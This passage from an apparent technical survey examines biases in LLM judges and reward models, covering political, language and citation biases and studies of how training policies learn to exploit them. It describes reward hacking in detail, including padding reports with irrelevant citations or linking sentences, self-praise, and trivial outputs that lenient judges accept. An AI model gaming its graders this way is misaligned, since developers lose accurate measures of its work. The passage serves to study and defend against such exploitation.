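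On 100 responses, the panel's average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with human ratings, so they account for about 39% of the variation in those ratings. Such a panel can detect large average shifts over hundreds of responses, but many individual labels will be wrong, and a reward depends on individual labels. The judges also agreed less with each other as the task became harder. The correlations between their rankings were at least 0.91 for responses without user information, but only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shift that occurred when a user gave both an identity and an opinion.

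People do not always agree on these labels either. In a validation exercise for *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (2025), three people labelled political documents as left, centre or right, and their agreement rate was 64.0%.

AI developers use model graders in political tests. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes two from 2025. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants, and graded the answers for bias. Anthropic used paired prompts to have its model argue opposing positions, then compared the responses. These tests measure whether an assistant treats the two sides alike. A grader with its own tilt could hide unequal treatment or report it where none exists. Before relying on such a test, an auditor can check the grader by giving it pairs of answers that readers from both sides consider equally helpful and seeing whether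 it reports a difference.

A judge that identifies the type of bias gives a human reader something specific to check, which a stance score of +3 alone does not. Fu and colleagues adapted OpenAI's approach and had their judges flag four faults: ignoring trade-offs, using loaded wording, leaving out one side's facts, and making moral claims that go beyond the evidence. When a user stated an opinion, the share of responses that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28%.

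### Language and culture

A grader may also score the same answer differently depending on its language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had four judges and four reward models score professional translations of the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web, such as Hindi and Hebrew, generally received higher scores than English, French or Italian, and the average judge score varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its score was −0.81.

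The usual accuracy test does not reveal that a judge scores some languages higher than others, because both answers in a pair are in the same language and gain equally. One Skywork reward model chose the better answer in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. When the researchers accepted every answer that scored above the model's overall median, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. In separate tests of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the gaps between the most and least accepted languages were smaller, at 14 to 33 percentage points. A separate threshold for each language would help, but it requires software that identifies the language. When the researchers wrapped Hindi content in English, a common tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English, and the share accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

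In GRPO, a bonus for a language affects training only if some answers in a group switch to another language. A developer who trains a model in several languages should therefore specify which language each answer must use and check that the policy complies.

Zhou and colleagues also found that graders tended to give higher scores to text that was harder for them to predict. This seems to conflict with familiarity bias, but the tests for that bias compare answers within one language. Within a language, the relation between predictability and score varied by subject and grader. The language still affected the score after the researchers controlled for predictability.

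Cultural questions add another difficulty because the preferred answer may differ between countries. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models gave inconsistent rewards across languages on such questions, and that some favoured English. Zhou and colleagues found that English was among the lowest-scoring languages, but they compared scores for identical content and did not study cultural preferences. An auditor has to measure both cultural preferences and differences in scores for identical content across languages.

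Scores can still differ by first language when everyone writes in English. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used a fine-tuned open model to score 12,100 essays by people with 11 first languages. Among writers in the same proficiency band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages. The training data did not explain the pattern. If the bands are wide, however, one group may write somewhat better within each band, and some of the gap could reflect that difference in quality.

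A study of GPT-4o makes it more likely that bias is part of the explanation. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), the model scored argumentative essays from a collection of over 25,000 by students and tried to infer each writer's background. Scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when the model correctly identified them as non-native. This does not prove that the inference caused the larger errors, because the essays that reveal a writer's first language most clearly may also be the hardest to score. An auditor can test whether it did by having the judge grade the same essay again with a different first language stated for its author.

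## Grading citations and the sources behind them

A judge grading an essay on compulsory voting can't check its verdict against anything outside the essay. A citation is easier to grade, because the judge can read the source and see whether it contains what the answer claims. Developers have therefore built separate rewards for citations, which they use mainly to train deep research agents. These are language models that search the web or a document collection and write a long report with sources.

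### What a citation reward pays for

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent partly on such a reward, and *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei et al., 2026) adapted the reward for an agent of the same size.

1. Software splits the report into claims. Each passage that the policy has marked with a citation is a cited claim, and the text between these passages counts as uncited claims.
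2. The software checks whether each cited source is one that the search tools returned while the policy was working on the report.
3. A judge reads each cited claim beside the retrieved text and scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none). For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a source. The claim scores 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
4. The judge scores the relevance of the cited text as 1 or 0. Uncited claims automatically get 1.
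5. The software combines the scores:

claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × format score

A claim with 0 for both support and relevance scores 0. In DR Tulu, the format score is the share of cited sources that pass the check in step 2, and a report without citations gets 0. DeepRubric also pays for the number of sources and their distribution:

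format score = valid share × meaningful share × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

The meaningful share is the proportion of cited passages longer than a few words. Spread runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when citations are evenly distributed through the report. Count is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

Suppose the policy writes a short report on stomach ulcers with four claims.

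| Claim | Cited text | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most ulcers come from a bacterium or from painkillers | The same statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two weeks of antibiotics clear the infection in 95% of patients | The same treatment, with a success rate of 85% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ulcers have become rarer since 1990 | A recipe for low-acid meals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A linking sentence that introduces the treatments | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

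The average claim score is 0.67. All three sources are valid, so the count is 0.5. Together with a spread of 0.8, this gives a format score of 0.88. The citation reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.75. The format score contributes 0.35 of that.

Now suppose all three citations lead to retrieved texts on unrelated subjects. The cited claims score 0, the linking sentence still scores 1, and the format score stays the same, so the citation reward is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50. If the policy cited nothing, the three factual claims would still score 0, but the format score would also be 0 under DR Tulu's rule, leaving a reward of 0.15. Citing three irrelevant sources therefore raises the reward from 0.15 to 0.50.

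In DeepRubric, the citation reward makes up 0.2 of the total reward, and a separate reward for the report's structure adds 0.04 if the report contains any citation. A report can gain up to 0.12 from the form of its citations, and the same amount from their support and relevance. The reward for form probably matters most early in training. Once every report in a GRPO group has valid citations, they all receive nearly the same reward for form, which cancels out. The rewards for count and spread can still differ between reports, but they are small. Going from three sources to six adds 0.04 to the citation reward and 0.008 to the total.

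The policy can also raise its score by adding linking sentences. If it adds four more between the citations in the ulcer report, the average claim score rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and the citation reward by 0.10. Correcting the cure rate in the second claim would raise the reward by only 0.05.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the score. Under DeepRubric's prompt, a claim can be rated as partially supported when more than half of it matches the source, even if a small part contradicts it. The sentence with the wrong cure rate therefore still gets a claim score of 0.67, although the cure rate may matter more to a patient than anything else in the sentence. The prompt describes full support as the statement and source being "almost identical", which favours copying over combining several sources. Shao and colleagues mention that a policy can raise its citation score by copying word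 for word, and they penalise this with criteria written during training (described in a later section).

Under step 2, an invented reference gets no citation reward because it is not among the search results. It can still get the 0.04 that DeepRubric's structure reward gives for any citation. Step 2 does not test whether the source is accurate or up to date. The judge reads only the retrieved extract, so it may also miss a qualification elsewhere in the document.

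A citation reward may have to stay on for the whole run. Shao and colleagues switched theirs off after 650 training steps because the scores had stopped improving and the extra judge calls slowed training. Citation performance later dropped, and they switched the reward back on from step 3,350 until the run ended at step 4,000. This was a single run, so other changes in the policy may have contributed to the drop.

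### How well judges check support

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on the same two decisions, relevance and support, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They started with a long report on 25 topics, including Amtrak and penguins, and introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. There were 19 kinds of error, such as changing a date, swapping cause and effect, or linking to a page on another subject. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so it does not support the claim.

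The report contained 624 pairs of a claim and a source. Six language models labelled every pair. A human reviewer then checked all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. In the final labels, 79.3% of the sources were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim.

The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted citations that are good) and recall (the share of good citations that the judge accepts). On relevance, F1 ranged from 0.700 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.908 for GPT-5-mini. But because most of the sources are relevant, a judge that accepted every source would score 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and would be zero for that judge, ranged from 0.322 to 0.636.

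On support, F1 ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6. All the 95% intervals overlap, so Leung and colleagues found no significant difference. A paired test might still find one, since the judges all graded the same citations. Price was a poor guide to accuracy. Opus 4.6 cost 49 times as much per decision as GPT-OSS-120B, while GPT-5-mini, which did best on relevance, was the third cheapest.

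Judges with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of error. For example, suppose a judge accepts 80% of good citations and 10% of bad ones. If 18.4% of 1,000 citations are good, as in the benchmark, it accepts 147 of the 184 good ones and 82 of the 816 bad ones, so about 36% of the citations it accepts are bad. If 90% of the citations were good, the same judge would accept 720 good ones and 10 bad ones, and only 1.4% of the accepted citations would be bad.

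Two of the judges in the benchmark have very different error rates. In the table, the F1 scores and the shares of good citations accepted come from the published results, and the other rows are calculated from them. Pass-rate drift is the judge's pass rate minus the pass rate of the human-checked labels.

| Grading of support | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations accepted (%) | 82 | 53 |
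| Bad citations accepted (%) | about 14 | about 2 |
| Pass-rate drift (points) | about +8 | about −7 |
| Bad citations among those accepted (%) | about 43 | about 16 |

GPT-OSS-120B seems the safer choice for filtering a finished report, but it is less clear which model is better as a reward. GPT-5.4-mini separates good citations from bad ones more strongly, giving them average rewards of 0.82 and 0.14. That is a gap of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B. The choice depends on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. For example, a policy can learn to write more claims that mix true and false parts if GPT-5.4-mini mostly accepts them, or to copy its sources if GPT-OSS-120B mostly rejects good citations that paraphrase.

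The eight judges were more often too strict than too lenient. They rejected between about 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the kind of error, but they also rejected many citations that did support their claims. All eight rated fewer sources as relevant than were marked relevant in the human-checked labels, with pass rates between 42.9% and 72.0%. Leung and colleagues suggest that training with a strict judge could lead a policy to hedge or cite less, but they did not train a policy to test this.

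The judge is strict about relevance partly because it is prompted to check whether the source provides supporting information. A judge that takes this literally marks a false claim down twice, once for support and once for relevance. Most disagreements about relevance concerned sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. A developer should be able to reduce this double penalty by defining relevance only by topic.

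The ranking of the judges is uncertain for two other reasons. All the pairs come from one document, and the judges that lead on relevance (GPT-5-mini) and support (Claude Opus 4.6) were also among the six models that produced the initial labels. On the cases the human reviewer had to decide, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but Opus fell behind GPT-5.4-mini on support, with an F1 of 0.672 against 0.780. A developer can use the benchmark's design to choose a judge, but should replace its report with reports written by the policy that will be trained.

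### Whether references sway a grade

The judges in that benchmark could read the sources. A judge given only the answer sees just a name and a date for each source, and may reward a reference that doesn't support the claim, an error called authority bias.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues reported that adding fake references to an answer swayed both human and language-model judges. In an appendix to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues found that adding references to answers did not help. The two experiments used different answers and different ways of asking for a verdict, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a reference does not raise every judge's grade. In the October 2026 repeat of the CALM tests, the effect of fake references had also changed in newer judges. An auditor therefore can't rely on a result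 from 2024 and has to test the judge that will supply the reward.

Search Arena, a 2025 collection of votes on answers by models with web search, found that people, too, preferred answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to reward the number of citations. DR Tulu took some of its training questions from Search Arena but used a judge to score the answers.

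*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, AuthorityBench, which used 220,564 prompts. Each prompt presents a true or false claim from general knowledge, science, law or medicine, with a real citation, an invented one or none. Each citation gives an author, a publication and a year. The tested models responded to the claims and did not grade answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly. Another model, Qwen3-8B, received the correct answer and labelled each response as hallucinated or not. Its labels agreed well with human ones on 1,500 responses (a kappa of 0.83).

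Invented citations raised error rates most when the claim was true. The error rate on true claims rose in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. GPT 5.4 mini's rate went from 17.6% without a citation to 37.3% with an invented one, and DeepSeek V3.2's went from 13.0% to 16.3%. Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations can make models deny correct facts. But Qwen3-8B gave only a yes-or-no label, so the rates do not show how many of the errors were outright denials.

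On false claims, invented citations lowered the error rates of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini by up to 13.9 points, and raised those of both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by up to 4.6. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed. The first three models did better on false claims but worse on true ones, which is what would happen if a citation made them more inclined to reject any claim. If they behaved the same way as judges, they would mark down answers that cite sources, the opposite of authority bias. The Gemma and Phi models did worse on both kinds of claim, so citations seem to have made them less able to tell true from false.

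Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models. Part of this effect may come from how the benchmark was built, because the general-knowledge claims had no citations of their own and the researchers borrowed author, publication and year from the other three subjects. A model that rejects a fact about a film because the citation names a medical journal is responding to a real mismatch. General knowledge also had the highest error rates for true claims with invented citations, between 35% and 77%, while legal claims were the least affected.

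The benchmark also varied the prestige of the publication, using 480 titles in four tiers, and the regional origin of the author's surname. Neither noticeably affected whether these models accepted a claim. However, the models did not have to choose between two sources that disagree, where prestige would be more likely to matter.

Other signals in the prompt can sway a judge in a similar way. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reviews earlier work in which judges moved towards a previous score shown to them, even when told to disregard it. It also cites a study in which judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it. How far a judge defers to such a signal seems to depend on the task and on how the prompt presents the signal.

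### Do rewards teach models to invent references?

If graders favour answers with more references and never look them up, a policy could earn reward by inventing references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) investigates whether this explains the fake citations that language models produce. Naboulsi registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

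The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third asked for works that don't exist, so any citation given in reply to those is false. Twelve open models answered from memory: the base, supervised fine-tuned, preference-trained and final versions of Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and of OLMo 2 at 13 billion. The models answered each question under four prompts: a neutral one, one that asked for at least two citations, one that allowed the model to admit uncertainty, and one that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

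Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fake one from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Asking for a longer answer raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase. The base models' low rates should be interpreted cautiously because those models rarely cite anything. Only 5.3% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76.3% for the final version. The decrease also did not occur in every base model. When Naboulsi added three more models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B produced more fake citations if asked for sources, as the post-trained models did.

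Fabrication rose steeply after post-training for all three kinds of question. The registered prediction was that it would rise most for rarely cited works, where an honest answer is possible but difficult. With fifteen models, the rise for these works was, if anything, slightly smaller than for well-known ones.

The timing of the rise also weakens the reward explanation. Compared with the base model, the odds of a fake citation were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference training, where they stayed in the final version. Supervised fine-tuning involves no grader, so a reward in these training runs cannot have directly caused the first and largest increase, though the example answers could have come from models shaped by earlier rewards. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations are possibly a form of reward hacking but that his study does not prove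 it, since the models may have been following the instruction to cite. Testing whether rewards cause fake citations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Naboulsi also built a simple grader that looks only at surface features of the citations and never checks whether a work exists. He trained it on Tülu 3 answers and tested it on OLMo 2. It scored the final model's answer higher than the base model's in 85.8% of pairs, mainly because the final model cited more. The figure was 78.8% among pairs whose citation counts differed by no more than one, but this control is weak because it still includes pairs in which one answer has a single citation and the other has none. The grader is artificial, so the experiment shows what a count-based reward would favour but doesn't establish what developers' graders favour.

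For someone building a citation check, the most useful part of the study may be how hard it was to tell which citations were fake. Naboulsi first looked up 40,840 citations in five databases. These lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, because a work that is missing from a database may still exist. He then had a language model with web search re-examine 31,980 citations that the databases had called fake or could not verify. At first he trusted the databases whenever they reported that a work was real. This rule had worked on earlier data but failed on the new answers, so he had 6,852 more citations judged again. The correction raised the measured rate of fake citations, for post-trained models asked for citations, from 57.2% to 73.7%.

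One person made all the human labels, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. During part of the data collection, the judge's web search worked less well and failed to confirm some real works, which would make the rates of invented works from that period too high. The judge was supposed to flag real works cited for claims they do not contain, but it never used that label, so the results cover only invented works. The main contrast between base and post-trained models appeared both before and after the correction, but individual verdicts from such a pipeline are less dependable.

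### Whether a source is still in force

A claim can be wrong even if its source exists and supports it, because a later document may have replaced the source. This happens with laws, contracts and technical standards. Developers sometimes give the judge a record of which documents have replaced which, but these records are often incomplete. Shah and colleagues tested what judges do when a replacement is missing from the record.

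They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards, whose publisher lists every replacement. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a question asking which document specified a certain standard on a given date, together with four kinds of answer:

- a wrong answer that cites the old document after its replacement
- a correct answer that cites the new document
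- a correct answer that cites the old document at a date before its replacement
- a correct answer that cites an older document from a different pair, which a newer one has updated but not replaced

Each judge saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents in a pair, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the judge gave replacement as the reason. When the prompt also included a correct line from the record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

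The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
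| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, and deleting a different random half of the replacements produced the same drop. The wording "no replacement recorded" is literally true, but judges given it still missed most of the errors they had stopped catching. Describing the record as unverified or incomplete helped three of the judges, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. All the tests used one collection of standards, and 24 errors per judge are too few to rank the judges.

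The judges left some errors unreported because the form they had to fill in did not list a conflict between the record and the documents as a permitted reason. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges used it for three or fewer. A developer can easily add such an option to the judge's output and send the flagged cases to a person.

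The correct record does reduce false reports of replacement. Judges that saw only the documents made this error for 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that had been updated but not replaced. All of the misreported documents had nearly the same title as the newer document, so the judges may have treated similar titles as a sign of replacement. With the correct record, three judges made no such errors and Claude made 4. In a few cases the newer document introduced a new version of a protocol, and a reader might reasonably agree with the judge that it was the one to cite.

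The results suggest keeping the two checks separate. Software can look up the cited document in the record while the judge reads the documents without seeing the record, and the answer fails if either check finds a replacement. From the published counts, this combination with Gemini would have caught 47 of the 48 errors, compared with 25 when Gemini saw the faulty record, but it would also have kept Gemini's 6 false alarms. A developer using it as a reward would have to decide whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm.

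### Reliable sources and familiar sources

There is little direct evidence on whether judges prefer highly cited papers, established outlets or popular websites when they grade a report. AuthorityBench found no prestige effect, which is some evidence against a strong preference. Khurana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues, which found that language models prefer information backed by institutions, but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. If a grader is swayed by repetition in this way, a policy could exploit it by citing several pages that repeat one another.

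A citation reward can favour familiar sources even if its judge has no such preference. In DR Tulu and DeepRubric, the policy can earn credit only for sources that the search tools return. If the search engine ranks popular sites first, the policy will mostly cite them, even if the judge grades them fairly. For about 5,000 of their roughly 9,000 training questions, Shao and colleagues also had a language model write the initial rubric from search results. For general web questions, it used the top ten results. A report that repeats those pages will meet more of the criteria than one that relies on a better but less prominent source.

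The age of the collection can have a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues based part of their rubrics on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. If a subject has changed since then, the judge compares the report with outdated evidence, and a policy that gives current information may lose reward. Their agent searched the same collection during training, so it had little chance to find newer information.

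Gaps in databases also put obscure sources at a disadvantage. The academic indexes in Naboulsi's study do not cover US court opinions, so he treated a legal citation that the specialist database could not match as unverifiable rather than fake. Without that rule, his pipeline would have counted many real but little-known opinions as fake. A reward that gives zero to any source missing from an index penalises obscure sources, and the policy can learn to avoid them. The developer can reduce the problem by treating "not found" and "found not to exist" as separate outcomes.

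Some preference for established sources is justified, but how much depends on the question put to the judge. If the judge is deciding whether a passage supports a claim, the publisher's name is irrelevant, because the answer depends only on the passage and the claim. An auditor can show the judge the same passage under the name of a national newspaper and then of an unknown blog, and any change in the verdict is a bias. The prompts in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues include the source's web address, so a judge could react to it, and leaving the address out would prevent this.

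If the judge has to decide whether a claim is true, the source's record of accuracy is evidence, and a careful reader would use it. In that case the auditor needs claims that specialists have checked, from both established and lesser-known sources, and can calculate

prestige tilt = (acceptance rate for established sources − acceptance rate for lesser-known sources) − (accuracy of established sources − accuracy of lesser-known sources).

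Suppose specialists find that 90% of the claims from established sources are correct and 60% of those from lesser-known ones. A judge that accepts claims at those same rates has a tilt of zero, because the established sources' record justifies their advantage. If the judge instead accepts only 30% of the claims from lesser-known sources, its tilt is 30 percentage points. A judge with zero tilt could still accept the wrong 60% of claims from lesser-known sources, so the auditor should also check how many correct ones it rejects.

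The most informative cases are those in which the less familiar source has the better evidence. For example, a newspaper may misreport a court's decision while the opinion is in a database that few people visit. Given both texts, a language-model judge that weighs reliability should prefer the opinion, because it is the decision the newspaper describes. If the judge prefers the newspaper but changes its verdict when the auditor removes the sources' names, it is rewarding familiarity.

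## Which biases training finds and amplifies

Testing a judge shows which features it rewards, but not which of them a policy will learn to produce. That also depends on the policy and on the questions. A judge might give full marks to anything written in Latin verse, but a policy that never writes Latin verse would never collect them. Under GRPO, a bias grows only if three conditions hold:

- The policy already produces the feature now and then.
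- The judge gives answers with the feature a higher grade.
- The higher grade stands out within the group, since a bonus that every answer earns cancels out.

Two studies from 2026 test these conditions. One plants a bias in the judge, and the other plants flawed answers in the policy.

### A bias planted in the judge

Wang and colleagues, who split a judge's score into quality, bias and noise, built a training environment called CHERRL around that split. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B provided the clean reward by grading each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second copy looked for one chosen feature and added 0.5 when it found it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the sum.

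Wang and colleagues tested four features separately: particular words, a friendly tone with good wishes, a fixed three-part layout, and self-praise (a statement in the answer that it is a good answer). They tested each on two sets of questions, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench. In six of the eight settings the policy hacked the reward, so the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The policy did not pick up the friendly tone on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find them in time, but they did not train for longer to check.

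They date the onset of hacking to the step at which there is both a gap between the average proxy and clean rewards and a substantial share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result. The gap equals 0.5 times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so at their gap thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12, 16% to 24% of answers already earn it, and the policy must have started learning the habit earlier.

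The table gives results for the six settings with hacking and the two clean runs. IFBench tests the instruction-following policies, and HealthBench tests the medical ones. Arena-Hard is a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers. The odds ratio is explained below.

| Training questions | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | IFBench or HealthBench | Arena-Hard |
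|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | n/a | n/a | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | None | n/a | n/a | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
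| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench, 42.8 on HealthBench and 10.3 on Arena-Hard. The bonus for self-praise did the most harm, leaving the medical policy at 36.1 instead of the 47.4 it would have reached with the clean reward. The policies that learned the friendly tone or the favoured words still finished slightly above the untrained model on HealthBench. A developer who compared them only with that model would have seen an improvement and missed that the clean reward would have raised the score further.

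Arena-Hard would have been a poor way to detect this problem. The self-praising VerInstruct policy scored almost 10 points below the clean one on IFBench but 2 points above it on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model comparing the answers may favor the same features that the policy had learned to produce.

### Why some biases surface early

Wang and colleagues explain the onsets by how closely each feature is tied to good answers at the start. They looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. If 5% of good answers and 9% of poor ones praised themselves, it would be about 0.53. When a feature tends to accompany good answers, training on quality makes both more common, and the bonus soon speeds this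 up. A feature that tends to accompany poor answers has to spread even though the clean reward discourages it.

Within each set of questions, the onsets come in exactly the order the odds ratios predict, but three features would do so by chance one time in six. The researchers report that the relation held when they reran two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, but their figures fit it less well when the two settings are compared. At both bonus sizes, the layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), yet its onset came about 190 steps later. This suggests that something else matters as much, though it doesn't refute the account, because the questions differ too. The obvious candidate is how often the policy produced each feature at the start, which the odds ratio doesn't measure.

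The size of the bonus mattered less than one might expect. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench and from step 316 to step 262 for the layout on VerInstruct. This is probably partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of a bonus when the answers are otherwise alike.

After the onset, most of the features spread quickly. With the standard bonus, the share of answers using the favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the bonus. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A policy may therefore be slow to exploit a preference for a feature that is hard for it to produce.

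### Flawed answers planted in the policy

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, left the judges alone and changed how often the policy produced each flaw. Their judges decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, and some of them accept certain trivial outputs that contain no solution at all. The researchers predicted which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first by calculating each pattern's exposure:

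exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers sampled per training step (256 here), p is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and f is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is therefore the expected number of answers per step that show the pattern and are wrongly rewarded.

On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too few for training to find. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions and rotated the shares so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. The judges' false-positive rates stayed the same throughout.

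The 36 main runs used seven judges and lasted 300 steps each. In 12 of them, the policy came to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2. The false-positive rate was better at the easier task of separating patterns the policy exploited at all from those it ignored. In the 24 runs used for this comparison, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an ignored one 97.4% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 93.7% of the time.

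Six further runs had only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure conflicted with one of its two factors. The researchers recorded their predictions before training. The figures below are from one of these runs.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's answers (%) | 2.13 | 0.59 |
| False-positive rate (%) | 61 | 90 |
| Expected appearances per step | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Exposure (wrongly rewarded answers per step) | 3.3 | 1.4 |

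The policy exploited pattern A, starting at step 60, within the predicted window of steps 44 to 153. An auditor who tested only the judge would have worried about pattern B instead. In all six runs, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first.

A developer who makes the judge reject pattern A may only redirect the policy to another pattern. The researchers tried this kind of patch in four other runs. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the outcome did not change. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first. This delayed exploitation by 10 and 20 steps, after which the policy exploited a different pattern.

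The prediction covers only the first pattern to take hold. In a repeat of the example with a different random seed, pattern A took hold at step 50 and pattern B at step 70, and B had replaced A by the end. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers, so both patterns did better than average. Once A filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached A's rate of 61%, which left A with little advantage, while B, at 90%, still had one. B can take over only if the policy still produces it occasionally. In the run shown in the table, the policy had stopped producing B, and A stayed in place.

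### Why only hard questions produced exploitation

Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of training runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in the difficulty of the problems. The untrained policy solved the hard problems about 17% of the time and the easy ones about 76% of the time. The policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems in 7 of the 12 pairs and on the easy problems in none.

The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, since they accepted about 15% of the patterned answers in both sets. The difference lay in the competition within each group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of all answers to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. When a judge accepts a share q of all answers and a share f of those with the pattern, the pattern's average advantage is about

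(f − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this gives 0.41/0.40, or about +1.0, on hard problems. On easy problems it gives −0.03/0.48, or about −0.06, so training would slightly discourage the pattern, because an honest attempt earns the reward more often.

The two sets of problems also came from different sources, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the arithmetic suggests that a biased judge is most dangerous on problems the policy cannot yet solve. A developer who fills a training run with difficult questions because they offer the most to learn also makes the policy most likely to learn shortcuts.

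### Judges with nothing planted

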